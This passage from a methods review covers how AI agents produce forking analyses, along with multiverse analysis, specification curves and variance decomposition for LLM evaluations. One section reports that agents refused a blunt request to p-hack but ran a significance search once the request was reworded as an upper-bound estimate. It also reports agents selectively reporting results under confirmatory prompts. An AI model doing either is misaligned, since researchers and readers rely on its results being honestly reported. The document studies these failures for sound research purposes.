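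Language models extracted the decisions from each script and grouped them into forks. A fork is a question that one analysis can answer in only one way, such as how to treat players whose skin tone nobody had rated. The map has 317 forks, but most analyses never reached most of them. Balaji and colleagues call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and they were divided over it. They measure division by the effective number of options,

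1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is the share of analyses that took one option, with never reaching the fork counted as an option too. If every analysis reached a fork, an 80–20 split would give 1.47 and a 70–30 split 1.72. The threshold is 1.5, and 17 forks were pivotal.

How an agent calculated standard errors had the strongest link to whether it declared the hypothesis supported. But a model based on 36 forks predicted only 29% of the variation in these verdicts. The agents' choices were also not randomly assigned, so the links may not be causal.

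The map also shows that written reports leave out many decisions. Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams' from the text alone. A checklist written in advance would also miss many, because 60% of the most common decisions matched nothing in the list Bertran and colleagues had used. The study had only 19 human scripts, too few to tell whether agents and people favour different choices.

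### Requests that agents refused and accepted

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents search for significant results on request. According to *p-hacking-skills*, a free software package for studying such searches, they ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct, but they complied when the prompt asked for an upper-bound estimate and told them to try alternative approaches and report the most significant one. The agents then wrote code that ran through many combinations of settings and ranked the results by significance.

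This safeguard stops only a researcher who asks bluntly. The agent should not refuse the reworded request as well, because an upper bound can be useful. *p-hacking-skills* argues that the agent should compute the bound, report the whole search, and make clear that the selected p-value is not valid as an ordinary test.

Agents can also choose which results to report without changing the analysis. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which a prompt that favoured confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agent changed which results it reported but not the statistical analysis, so rerunning its code would not have revealed the problem. In a related test, Codex judged whether published results could be reproduced. A confirmatory prompt raised its accuracy on reproducible results from 62% to 74% but cut the share of non-reproducible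 results it detected from 90% to 60%. The modest effect of expectations that Bertran and colleagues found may therefore not hold for other agents and tasks.

### Cheap searches and readable logs

Each run in the study by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 42 runs, one for each human team, would cost about $70. *p-hacking-skills* ran a faster, automated search on artificial data with no true effect, using four common research designs. The search found a significant result in 33% to 97% of attempts, depending on the design, and typically took about a second or less. Researchers could already write such searches, but an agent makes them available to people who can't program.

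The volume of automated research is growing too. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes a project in which agents have written 651 papers without human guidance, more than most readers could check by hand.

AI agents can also make the search through possible analyses easier to inspect. An agent's log can list every model it fitted, in order, with the reason it gave for each, while a human analyst's discarded attempts are usually lost. Miao and colleagues could distinguish biased exploration from biased selection only because they had these logs.

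A full log also lets a reader judge how strong the evidence from a search is, by repeating the whole search on many datasets with no effect and counting how often the result is at least as strong as the original. In one example from *p-hacking-skills*, the best specification had a p-value of 0.001. The same search found a p-value at least that low in 64% of 200 datasets with no effect, so the original p-value was not evidence of an effect.

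Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested two open-source systems that automate whole research projects, looking for problems such as leaked data and results selected after the fact, and found several failures. Such failures were much easier to detect with logs and code than from the finished paper alone.

But a log covers only one run. A researcher who runs an agent ten times can publish the tenth log and delete the others, or leave out the prompt in which they told the agent what to find. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose their exact prompts along with code and data, which would help if researchers did so for every run. The reasons an agent gives in its log also need careful reading, since the pro-immigration agent gave a respectable reason for abandoning an unwelcome result.

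Reading the logs also costs money. Balaji and colleagues spent $804 mapping 223 analyses, or about $3.60 each, more than twice what Miao and colleagues paid to produce one. For now, the danger is more certain than the benefit, because anyone with an agent can search for a result, but readers can check the search only if the researcher keeps and shares all the logs.

### Whether runs of one model are independent analysts

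If 200 runs of one agent agree, a reader may be tempted to treat them like 200 research teams. How much the agreement is worth depends on how far the runs share their errors. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the average of n runs is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent analysts. For 207 runs, that is about 10 analysts if ρ is 0.1 and only 2 if ρ is 0.5. None of these studies measured ρ.

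Errors in different runs of one model are probably correlated well above zero, because the runs share the same training. Bertran and colleagues warn that agents may therefore have common blind spots. In their pilot runs, some agents reported the published football findings from memory instead of analysing the data, so agreement on a famous dataset may not reflect separate analyses. Human teams also share textbooks and software, but they differ in training and experience in ways that copies of one model do not.

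Using models from several companies should help, though how much is unclear. The m-values that Miao and colleagues obtained with Claude Code and Codex had a rank correlation of 0.93. Both agents may have covered the reasonable analyses well, or they may have shared the same habits. Their prompts also listed the same seven kinds of choice to vary.

Repeated runs of one model are more useful for testing whether a written method determines the result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football project and let them choose any details it didn't specify. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the missing details had made little difference to that result.

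## Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Running an agent many times produces a sample of the possible analyses, but the sample favors the choices the model tends to make. A researcher can instead write down the reasonable options for each decision and run every combination. Steegen et al. (2016) named this approach multiverse analysis. They varied how they processed the data, kept the statistical test fixed, and reported the p-values from every version.

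Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, developed a closely related method called specification curve analysis. In *Specification Curve* (2015), they varied the measures and the statistical model as well as the data processing. They plotted the estimates in order of size and, unlike Steegen et al., tested the whole set for significance.

### Building the set of specifications

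Both methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. List the decisions that could have gone differently, including software defaults.
2. For each decision, write down the options that fit the hypothesis, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another.
3. Combine the options and remove combinations that contradict themselves.
4. Run every remaining specification, or a random sample if there are too many.
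5. Report all the results and show which decisions change them.

Steegen et al. demonstrated their method on a published claim that fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original paper's first study, of 275 women, found the effect on religiosity with p = 0.012. Steegen et al. took alternative options from the same researchers' other papers where they could, including five definitions of the fertile days. The options made 180 combinations, but 60 were inconsistent because they used one measure of cycle length to estimate a woman's cycle and another to decide which women to exclude. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result.

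In the second study, the effect on four of the five outcomes was significant in 42% to 57% of the 210 combinations. The results depended heavily on how researchers classified women who had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect on social attitudes was nearly always significant if these women counted as single and never significant if they counted as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. recommend wording the relationship question more precisely, which would remove this choice and cut the 210 combinations to 70. Researchers can therefore use a multiverse analysis to find which part of their measurement to improve.

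Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset of a few thousand specifications when the full set is too large. A sample of 2,000 is enough to estimate the share of significant results to within about 2 percentage points, even if the full set contains millions.

A specification curve has two panels. The upper panel shows the estimates from smallest to largest, and the lower one marks the options used for each estimate. If the marks for one option cluster at one end, that option probably has a strong effect on the result. Cummins plotted configurations for simulated participants this way. *IPMAN* (2026) argues that such plots show the spread of the estimates better than they show which specifications produced them, so adding a simple table of the most influential choices often helps.

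### Testing the whole curve

The number of significant specifications is hard to interpret because they all use the same data, so their results are correlated.

Simonsohn and colleagues deal with this by randomly shuffling the group labels, which breaks any real link between group and outcome. They first summarise the curve from the real data in one number. They then shuffle the labels several hundred times, each time running all the specifications and calculating the same number. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets that give a number at least as extreme as the real one.

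The summary can be the median effect or the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction. It can also be a combined Z,

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_S) / √S

where S is the number of specifications and each z is one specification's p-value converted to a score on the standard normal distribution, with a minus sign if the effect goes the other way. If 48 specifications all gave z = 1, which is an unremarkable result, Z would be 6.9. That would be overwhelming evidence from 48 independent tests, but here it repeats one weak result 48 times. The researcher therefore has to compare Z with its values in the shuffled data, not with the normal distribution.

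The 2015 paper used the median and two counts. The table gives its results for three published claims, with p-values from 500 shuffles.

| Claim | Median effect | Predicted direction | Predicted direction and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with female names kill more people | 1.63 deaths (p = 0.46) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.16) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.85) |
| Job applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
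| These applicants gain less from a better CV | 2.0 points (p = 0.03) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.16) |

Nearly all the hurricane specifications pointed in the predicted direction, but 16% of the shuffled datasets were at least as one-sided. The journal had published four letters disputing the original analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues could show that the evidence was weak without deciding who was right, because the results looked like those from data with no effect.

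The result for CV quality is significant by the median but not by either count, so the choice of summary statistic is another researcher degree of freedom. Researchers should specify the statistic before running the test.

The test also works when some of the specifications use a faulty statistical model. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, simulated data with no effect and analysed them with a type of regression whose assumptions did not hold. Each regression gave a false positive over 40% of the time, while the joint test's false positive rate stayed at or slightly above 5%. This is because the joint test puts the comparison datasets through the same faulty regressions as the real one. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues generate the comparison datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing data.

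### Shuffling without new model calls

The test repeats the whole analysis hundreds of times, but a researcher who uses an LLM can usually limit the expense by reusing the outputs she already has.

In the chatbot study, the judge scores each answer without knowing which system wrote it. For each of the 200 questions, the researcher tosses a virtual coin and swaps the labels A and B if it lands heads. The swap only changes the sign of that question's score difference, because the judge would have given each text the same score under either label. She uses the same 200 tosses in every specification, because separate tosses would remove the correlation between specifications that the test has to account for. Then she recalculates the results and repeats with new tosses.

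With 24 judge configurations and 400 answers, the original study needs 9,600 judge calls. Rerunning the judge for each of a thousand shuffles would need 9.6 million more. Reusing the original scores needs no new calls, and the arithmetic takes a few seconds.

The shortcut fails if an earlier step used the labels. If the prompt told the judge which system wrote each answer, the judge might have given different scores with the labels swapped. Exclusion rules that treat the two systems differently cause a similar problem, although she can usually reapply them without new calls.

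### A worked example with 48 specifications

Suppose the researcher chooses four prompts, three judges, two source rules and two exclusion rules. With all four prompts, the judge scores how well an answer solves the customer's problem. The judge may use either the retailer's website alone or the website and established news outlets. When a reply contains no usable score, the researcher either drops the question or uses the judge's second reply, which she has stored. These choices give 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 specifications.

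The table shows invented results. Each cell gives B's average lead over A across eight specifications (four prompts times two exclusion rules), followed by the number of specifications in which the lead is significant. The standard error is 0.15 points in every specification, so a lead must exceed 0.29 points to be significant.

| Judge | Retailer's website only | News also allowed |
|---|---|---|
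| Judge 1 | 0.45 (8 of 8) | 0.15 (0 of 8) |
| Judge 2 | 0.40 (8 of 8) | 0.10 (0 of 8) |
| Judge 3 | 0.35 (7 of 8) | 0.00 (0 of 8) |

B leads in 44 of the 48 specifications, and 23 of those leads are significant. The estimates run from −0.07 to 0.52 points, with a median of 0.25. If she had run only one specification, she could have reported a clear win for B or no difference.

Changing the source rule has the largest effect, moving the average lead by 0.32 points, compared with at most 0.13 for the judge, 0.12 for the prompt and 0.02 for the exclusion rule. A variance decomposition would measure these contributions more formally. The results form two groups, one for each source rule, and no specification gives a lead between 0.22 and 0.28 points, so the median is misleading.

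If at least 23 specifications are significant in the same direction in 60 of 1,000 shuffled datasets, the joint p-value is 0.06. Chance produces such a result fairly often because the 24 specifications that share a source rule are similar and tend to become significant together.

The researcher should report that B scores higher when the judge relies only on the retailer's website, and that this lead mostly disappears when the judge also reads the news. She should not report "no effect" because of that p-value, or "B wins in 92% of specifications". She should then ask the retailer what its policies were on the day of the test. If the website was out of date, the judge was marking correct answers wrong under the website-only rule, and she should drop that rule.

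### Runs that fail

Some specifications produce no result. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran multiverse analyses of three published studies in computational social science and recorded these failures.

One of the studies had found that news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it. Every estimate from the 144 specifications was positive, and about two thirds were larger than the published one. However, some runs of the statistical models never finished. All the failures occurred with the original study's type of model and its two minimum thresholds, for keyword matches per article and articles per outlet. When Linde and colleagues ran each specification ten times, every one succeeded at least half the time. A researcher whose computer freezes may switch to another model, and readers would not know that the freeze had influenced the choice.

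Another study claimed that children who help others have more friends in class, and that children who are similarly helpful tend to be friends. The claim about helpful children held in all but 5 of 324 specifications. The claim about similarity held in only 47, and 41 of those measured similarity in the same way as the original. Between 3 and 12 of the 34 classrooms had a usable model, depending on the specification, which changed the precision of the results.

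The last case used language models. The original study had classified sentences by German politicians and found that politicians from left-leaning parties more often signalled warmth and cooperation. Linde and colleagues ran 960 specifications with LLMs and older text classifiers, and most estimates had the same direction as the original. But one LLM, Teuken, left more than half of the sentences unclassified, while Gemma 3 left under 1%. The failures were unevenly spread across the parties, so excluding the unclassified sentences could bias the comparison.

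This last analysis has two weaknesses. The original study used DeepSeek-V3 for its main result, and Linde and colleagues left that model out because they considered remotely hosted models impossible to reproduce. Their 960 specifications therefore don't include the published one. They also treated a sample of 2,100 sentences as equivalent to one of 15,000. Most estimates from the smaller sample were not significant, but a smaller sample has wider margins of error whether or not the finding is fragile.

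### A multiverse of 324 finance papers

AI agents can now run such analyses on a whole literature. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 re-examine 324 papers. The papers study 13 natural experiments, which are events, such as a change in trading rules, that affect some firms and not others. The agents estimated 62,409 specifications.

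Gao and Xiao tried to prevent the agents from choosing a grid that would give a particular result. After reproducing a paper's main estimate as well as possible, one agent listed every choice that could affect it, with a median of 26 choices and 215 options per paper. Another agent, the choice auditor, used a written rubric to rate each option, including the paper's own, as valid, questionable or invalid. It rejected 21% of the options, then picked the four to eight choices it considered most consequential, combined the remaining options and decided how to calculate the p-values. The agents did all of this before estimating any alternative specification.

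Gao and Xiao counted a specification as supporting a claim if the estimate had the published sign and p was below 0.10. On average, 68% of a paper's specifications had the published sign, but only 25% supported the claim. In 16% of the papers that claimed an effect, a single choice could decide the result, meaning the claim held in at least half of the specifications with one option and at most a tenth with another. In one paper, the claim held in 100%, 81% or 2% of specifications, depending on which of three accepted estimation methods the agent used.

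The 25% figure includes claims whose original estimates the agents failed to reproduce. They reproduced only 42% of the estimates, and the failures often occurred because the rebuilt data contained a different number of observations. Support averaged 41% for the reproduced claims and 14% for the rest, so the 41% figure is a better guide to the effect of analysis choices alone. A real effect can also lose significance when an option adds noise, so the 25% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the claims are false.

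Even 41% is far below the 74% of reanalyses that reached the original conclusion in the project by Aczel and colleagues. The two studies differ in field, method and question. Aczel and colleagues asked how often a competent analyst's preferred method confirms a claim, while Gao and Xiao gave equal weight to every combination in the grid, including many that perhaps no analyst would choose.

Gao and Xiao also show why ordinary robustness checks, which usually change one choice at a time, can reassure readers too much. Among the reproduced claims whose original specification the agents could identify, that specification supported the claim in 81% of cases. The figure was below 100% mainly because the auditor often calculated p-values differently. Average support fell to 64% with one choice changed, 57% with two and 47% with three or more.

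Gao and Xiao ran each paper once, with one choice auditor, so nobody knows how much another auditor's grid would have differed. The agents had also probably seen most of the papers in training.

### Applying the method to AI evaluations

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern brought the method to AI evaluation in their 2024 paper on fairness scores, *One Model, Many Scores*. They proposed it as a defence against fairness hacking, which means choosing an evaluation that makes a model look fair. In an invented example, a model wrongly rejects 10% of applicants from a large group, 12% of the 900 applicants from a second group and 30% of the 100 from a third. The largest gap is 20 points. If the evaluator merges the two smaller groups, as is common practice with small groups, the same model wrongly rejects 138 of the 1,000 applicants in the merged group, or 13.8%, and the gap shrinks to 3.8 points.

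Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) applied the method in *ASSERT* to a test of whether chatbots deceive users. ASSERT is Microsoft software that records every choice in an evaluation in a file and runs the evaluation from that file. One language model plays the user in 120 conversations with a chatbot, and a judge decides whether each conversation is free of deception. With GPT-5.5 as both chatbot and judge, 82% of conversations passed. New conversations under the same settings gave pass rates from 82% to 87%, so Fogliato and colleagues treat smaller changes as noise.

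Replacing the model that played the user raised the pass rate above 90%. Asking the judge for stronger evidence before it reported deception had a similar effect. The table compares three judges' scores for the same conversations.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 as chatbot | Opus 4.7 as chatbot | Grok 4.3 as chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

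GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge and last when Grok 4.3 is the judge, although Grok 4.3's three rates are too close together to separate with 120 conversations. The evidence that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 change places is much stronger, because each leads by 17 or 18 points when it is the judge. A company could use the same conversations and choose a judge that ranks its own model first.

As judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5's conversations nearly the same pass rate, but they agreed on only 10 of the 36 conversations that either judge marked as deceptive.

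A pass rate's sensitivity to changes in the test depends on the test's subject, so one evaluation's sensitivity is a poor guide to another's. In a test of crisis response, changing how the test provoked the chatbot moved the pass rate by more than 30 points. In a test of whether chatbots guess users' sensitive attributes, no change moved the pass rate by more than about 6 points.

The specification curve for deception also includes separate results for different kinds of conversation, such as ones where the user states something false and ones where the user asks for an official answer. These results measure behaviour in different situations, so they should not count as alternative answers to one question.

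### Unequal and duplicated options

Del Giudice and Gangestad addressed this problem in 2021 by dividing decisions into three types: those where the options are equivalent, those where some options are better than others or answer a different question, and those where the researcher doesn't know whether the options are equivalent. Researchers can combine equivalent options in one multiverse, but Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend separate analyses for the other two types. They also recommend removing options known to be worse, because a poor measure usually weakens the estimated effect and makes a sound finding look fragile.

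In the worked example, the researcher doesn't know which source rule is right, so she should report two curves, one for each rule. B's lead is significant in 23 of 24 specifications with the website alone and in none of 24 with news allowed. Reporting these results separately is much clearer than reporting 23 of 48. If half of her prompts had asked about politeness instead of about solving the problem, she would have needed separate curves for those prompts too.

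The classification can be difficult in practice. Linde and colleagues struggled to decide whether different text classifiers were equivalent. The original study had picked the one with the highest F1 score, which suggests the others were inferior. Linde and colleagues treated them as equivalent because an F1 score doesn't show whether the errors fall unevenly across parties. That is a good reason to keep several classifiers, but not one that fails on more than half of the sentences.

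Adding options can change the headline result even if each one is defensible. Suppose the researcher adds four more rules that allow news, differing only in how recent an article must be, and all give the same results as the existing one. The share of significant specifications falls from 48% to 16%. If she instead adds four near-copies of the website-only rule, the share rises to 80%. The shuffling test still has a false-positive rate near 5%, because the copies are also applied to the shuffled data, but its summary mostly reflects the copied rule.

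Large multiverses are especially open to this criticism. Linde and colleagues describe a dispute over a political science study that used 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in the field were fragile. Katrin Auspurg objected that most of the specifications were inferior and obscured the valid ones. Adding redundant specifications can also make a result look too stable. Linde and colleagues point out that a researcher with a billion observations could rerun an analysis a million times, dropping a different observation near the average each time, and get a million nearly identical results.

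Weighting the specifications could help, but researchers have not agreed on the weights. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) lists several proposals, including averaging over models and testing which individual specifications are significant while correcting for the number tried. Until a standard exists, reporting results for each important option is safer than reporting one percentage for the whole grid.

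### Shared bias and cost

All the specifications can give the same wrong result. Suppose all three judges prefer long answers and system B writes longer ones. B could then win in all 48 specifications, and the shuffling test would give a tiny p-value. The test shows that the judges' scores differ between the systems, but it can't show that B's answers are better.

A multiverse analysis built from uncorrected LLM labels can also produce a false result that is stable across specifications, so the researcher still needs human labels to correct the estimate in each one.

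The cost of varying a choice depends on where it comes in the pipeline. In the worked example, adding a third exclusion rule costs nothing if it only drops or rescores stored replies. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the judge calls from 9,600 to 19,200. If she also varied the chatbots' own settings, she would have to generate new answers before judging them. Linde and colleagues suggest varying only the most important choices, an approach sometimes called a mini-multiverse. This saves money but may miss important interactions.

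### Who chooses the grid

A researcher who picks her own robustness checks can pick ones that her result will pass. Gao and Xiao's agents found that papers did not mention 42% of the choices that most threatened their claims, and gave a sound reason or check for only 7%. The agents identified these choices after seeing the grid's results, which the original authors could not do, but the omissions still mean published checks offer limited protection.

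The objection also applies to a multiverse, because someone has to choose which options to include. Simonsohn and colleagues accept this, but reply that selectively choosing a whole family of analyses is harder to hide than selectively choosing one. This holds when readers know the field well, but less so for LLM pipelines, where few readers could tell which prompts or judges are missing from a grid.

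A stronger reply is that the researcher can preregister the grid. Preregistering a single specification stops her from choosing it after seeing the data, but, as Steegen et al. point out, it doesn't show whether another reasonable choice would have changed the result. Preregistering the whole grid does both. Linde and colleagues preregistered their own decisions this way and recommend registered reports, in which reviewers approve the plan before the analysis begins and can reject weak or redundant options.

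*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) describes a procedure for collecting options for the grid from many researchers. This makes it harder for one person to add or omit options selectively, though the researchers may still share the habits of their field.

No list will be complete, since researchers often think of a sensible option only after seeing the curve. They can run that option and report it as a later addition, but they should leave the registered results and joint test unchanged.

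## Measuring how much each choice contributes to error

A specification curve shows how far results spread when a researcher changes her choices, but it doesn't give her a margin of error to report with a single score. The usual margin accounts only for the choice of test questions. Variance decomposition splits the variation in scores among questions, prompts, judges and other sources, so she can calculate a margin that accounts for more of these sources and see which one to reduce first.

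### Why ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow

Suppose the researcher in the chatbot study wants to estimate what share of system B's answers are acceptable. One judge marks the answers to 400 questions 1 or 0, and 80% pass. The marks have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the standard error is 0.4/√400, or 2 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval is 80% plus or minus 3.9 points.

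This calculation uses only the differences between questions. It estimates how much the share would change if she drew another 400 questions and gave the answers to the same judge with the same prompt. A stricter judge would give a lower share, but she can't tell how much lower, because all her marks come from one judge.

Now suppose that the averages of different judges vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, or 3 points. The true value she wants is the average over all comparable questions and all suitable judges. With N questions and one judge, the real standard error is

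√(0.4²/N + 0.03²)

| Questions | Ordinary 95% margin | How often that interval contains the true value | Correct 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 88% | 9.8 points |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 72% | 7.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 20% | 5.9 points |

Adding questions makes the ordinary confidence interval less reliable, because it narrows around this judge's average rather than the average of all judges. With only one judge, the correct margin of error cannot fall below 5.9 points, no matter how many questions the researcher adds.

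### Total Evaluation Error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes Total Evaluation Error, a method that estimates these sources of error together. It applies generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. A pupil's essay mark, for example, depends on the topic, the marker and the day as well as the pupil. Classical test theory puts all the unwanted variation into a single error term, whereas generalizability theory estimates a separate variance component for each source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains this approach and applies it to human and LLM markers of a Chinese language exam. Researchers then use the variance components to predict the error of designs they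 haven't tried.

For an LLM pipeline, the model of a single score is roughly

Y = μ + α_i + ρ_v + λ_m + τ_h + (αρ)_iv + (αλ)_im + (ρλ)_vm + ε

where μ is the overall average and the other terms are departures from it:

- α_i is how much higher or lower item i scores than the average item
- ρ_v is the effect of prompt wording v
- λ_m is the leniency or strictness of judge m
- τ_h is the effect of temperature h
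- the terms in brackets are interactions, such as (αλ)_im for a judge who is unusually strict on one item
- ε is everything else, including differences between identical runs

The full version also includes interactions with temperature. It is called a mixed model because it combines random and fixed factors. Items, prompts and repeated runs are random factors. The researcher treats the ones she used as a sample from a larger set and wants her result to hold for that set. Temperature and the scoring method are fixed factors. Messing measures how far the average score moves between the chosen temperatures, rather than treating them as a random sample, because models behave so differently at 0 and 1.

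Judges can be treated as fixed or as a source of error, depending on the claim. If a company claims only that its product scores 80% according to one named judge, that judge is fixed and its leniency is part of the measurement. If the company claims that 80% of the answers are acceptable, another good judge should give about the same figure, so variation between judges counts as error. Messing's supplementary material lists judges as a fixed factor, but the intervals for Chatbot Arena allow for new judges.

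### Projecting the error of a new design

Once a pilot study has estimated the components, the researcher can predict the error of any design with N items, V prompts, M judges and R runs of each combination. At a single temperature, with judges as a random factor, the variance of the average score is

σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_judge/M + σ²_item×prompt/(NV) + σ²_item×judge/(NM) + σ²_prompt×judge/(VM) + σ²_rest/(NVMR)

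Extra items reduce the item term but not the prompt or judge terms. The item-by-judge term covers disagreements over particular answers, for example when one judge accepts a partial refund as a solution and another doesn't. These disagreements tend to cancel out over many items or judges. The prompt-by-judge term covers wordings that make one judge stricter but not another, and more items don't reduce it. The last term is often small, because every additional call reduces it.

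In the chatbot example, the variance of the single marks was 0.4², or 0.16. Suppose the researcher runs a pilot and estimates that 0.10 of this comes from items, 0.03 from item-by-judge interaction, 0.01 from item-by-prompt interaction and 0.02 from everything else. Suppose the standard deviation is also 3 points between judges and 1 point between prompts, with no prompt-by-judge interaction. The table shows what the researcher would gain by making four times as many judge calls.

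| Design | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Original: 400 items, one prompt, one judge, one run | 7.3 points |
| Four runs of each judgment | 7.2 points |
| Four prompts | 7.0 points |
| 1,600 items | 6.5 points |
| Four judges | 4.9 points |

A choice's share of the variance depends on whether we measure the variance of a single mark or of an average. Differences between judges account for 0.6% of the variance of a single mark but 64% of the variance of the average in the original design. Single marks vary mainly because the items differ, and averaging over 400 items removes most of that variation.

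### Results on safety and knowledge tests

Messing's safety results show a similar reversal. Three LLM judges scored 141 items from AILuminate, a benchmark of unsafe responses run by MLCommons, the nonprofit that paid Messing's salary for the work. The judges used five prompts and three temperatures, with each combination run eight times. The item-by-judge interaction was the largest random component of the variance in single scores, at about 44%. When scores were averaged, differences within the judge panel contributed 43.8% of the variance, the item-by-judge interaction 16.7% and prompt wording under 0.5%. The projections supported adding judges first and items second.

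In this test and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the full ones. Messing also checked how often the ordinary 95% interval from a single configuration contained the average over all 45 configurations. It did so 80% of the time for safety, and 49% of the time for ideology when the judges rated texts on a five-point scale.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing ran three models on 200 of its questions and found that differences between questions were the main source of error. The projections therefore showed that using calls on new questions would reduce error more than repeating old ones. In simulations with the same number of calls, following the projections roughly halved the error, measured against accuracy according to the answer key. This is stronger evidence than the check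 on the 45 configurations, because the answer key is independent of the pipeline.

The MMLU analysis also depended on excluding one prompt. Four of the five wordings told the model to answer with a letter. The fifth did not, and many replies to it ran too long and were incomplete, so Messing excluded it for failing the format requirement. If Messing had kept it and scored the incomplete replies as wrong, prompt-related variance would have made up 70% of the variance of the average. Excluding a faulty prompt is reasonable, but a finding that prompts hardly matter then applies only to prompts that someone has already checked.

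### Results on Chatbot Arena

For the third demonstration, Messing used 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Three LLM judges scored the same answers with five prompts each. With 100 comparisons, the ordinary interval from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage. With 2,000 comparisons, its coverage fell to 78%, while the corrected interval's coverage stayed at 95% or above.

The target in that test was the average over the same three judges and five prompts, so the result does not show that the average was right. The human votes are a better check. When the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with the voter from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the judges picked the better answer directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%. Averaging takes 15 times as many judge calls, so the second gain may not be worth the extra calls.

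Messing also used the earlier formula for the best of K scores to estimate how much a developer could gain by publishing only the best of many variants. Messing estimated the noise by resampling the 4,676 comparisons and set K at 27, the number of private variants Meta had tested. The table gives the gains in Elo points, the leaderboard's rating scale.

| How the leaderboard picks winners | Gain with 4,676 comparisons | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
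|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One LLM judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three LLM judges, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

Messing reports a 43% reduction in benchmark gaming, from 56 to 32 points, but this compares two ways of replacing human voters with LLM judges. Compared with the human voters that Chatbot Arena actually uses, the reduction is about 30%, and at the number of votes a new model typically has on the live leaderboard, it is only 3 points. The danger is greater for a leaderboard with a single judge, because that judge's preferences don't average out the way accumulating votes do.

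These figures assume that a developer can exploit noise from the choice of judge and prompt. If a leaderboard used the same judge for everyone, and that judge raised every model's score equally, no model would gain an advantage.

### A fixed benchmark or all similar questions

How wide an interval should be also depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in it.

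If a model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but as an estimate of generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on all questions of that kind, 80% has a margin of error of 7.8 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a similar example with two models that answer the same way every time. On 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Rerunning the test would never change the gap, but a new set of 100 questions easily could, because each score has a standard deviation of about 5 questions.

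Some benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, publish intervals based only on reruns. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. Its intervals are suitable for claims about those tasks but too narrow for claims about command-line work in general. They separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models and allowed for differences between tasks and between six harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Treating harnesses as a random sample is debatable, though, because they can measure different things, as the two for ARC-AGI-3 do.

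Keller and colleagues tested 22 LLMs on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. These resemble Messing's model but work on a transformed scale that keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the usual formula (the standard deviation divided by √n) gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. Some pairs of LLMs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a company could choose the definition of accuracy that favours its product.

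The NIST method splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency when the same question is repeated. Models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, they were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions. For that task, an evaluator with money for extra calls would therefore gain more from adding new questions than from repeating existing ones. This split cannot show the effect of a prompt or a judge, which is a serious gap for open-ended answers but matters less for multiple-choice tests.
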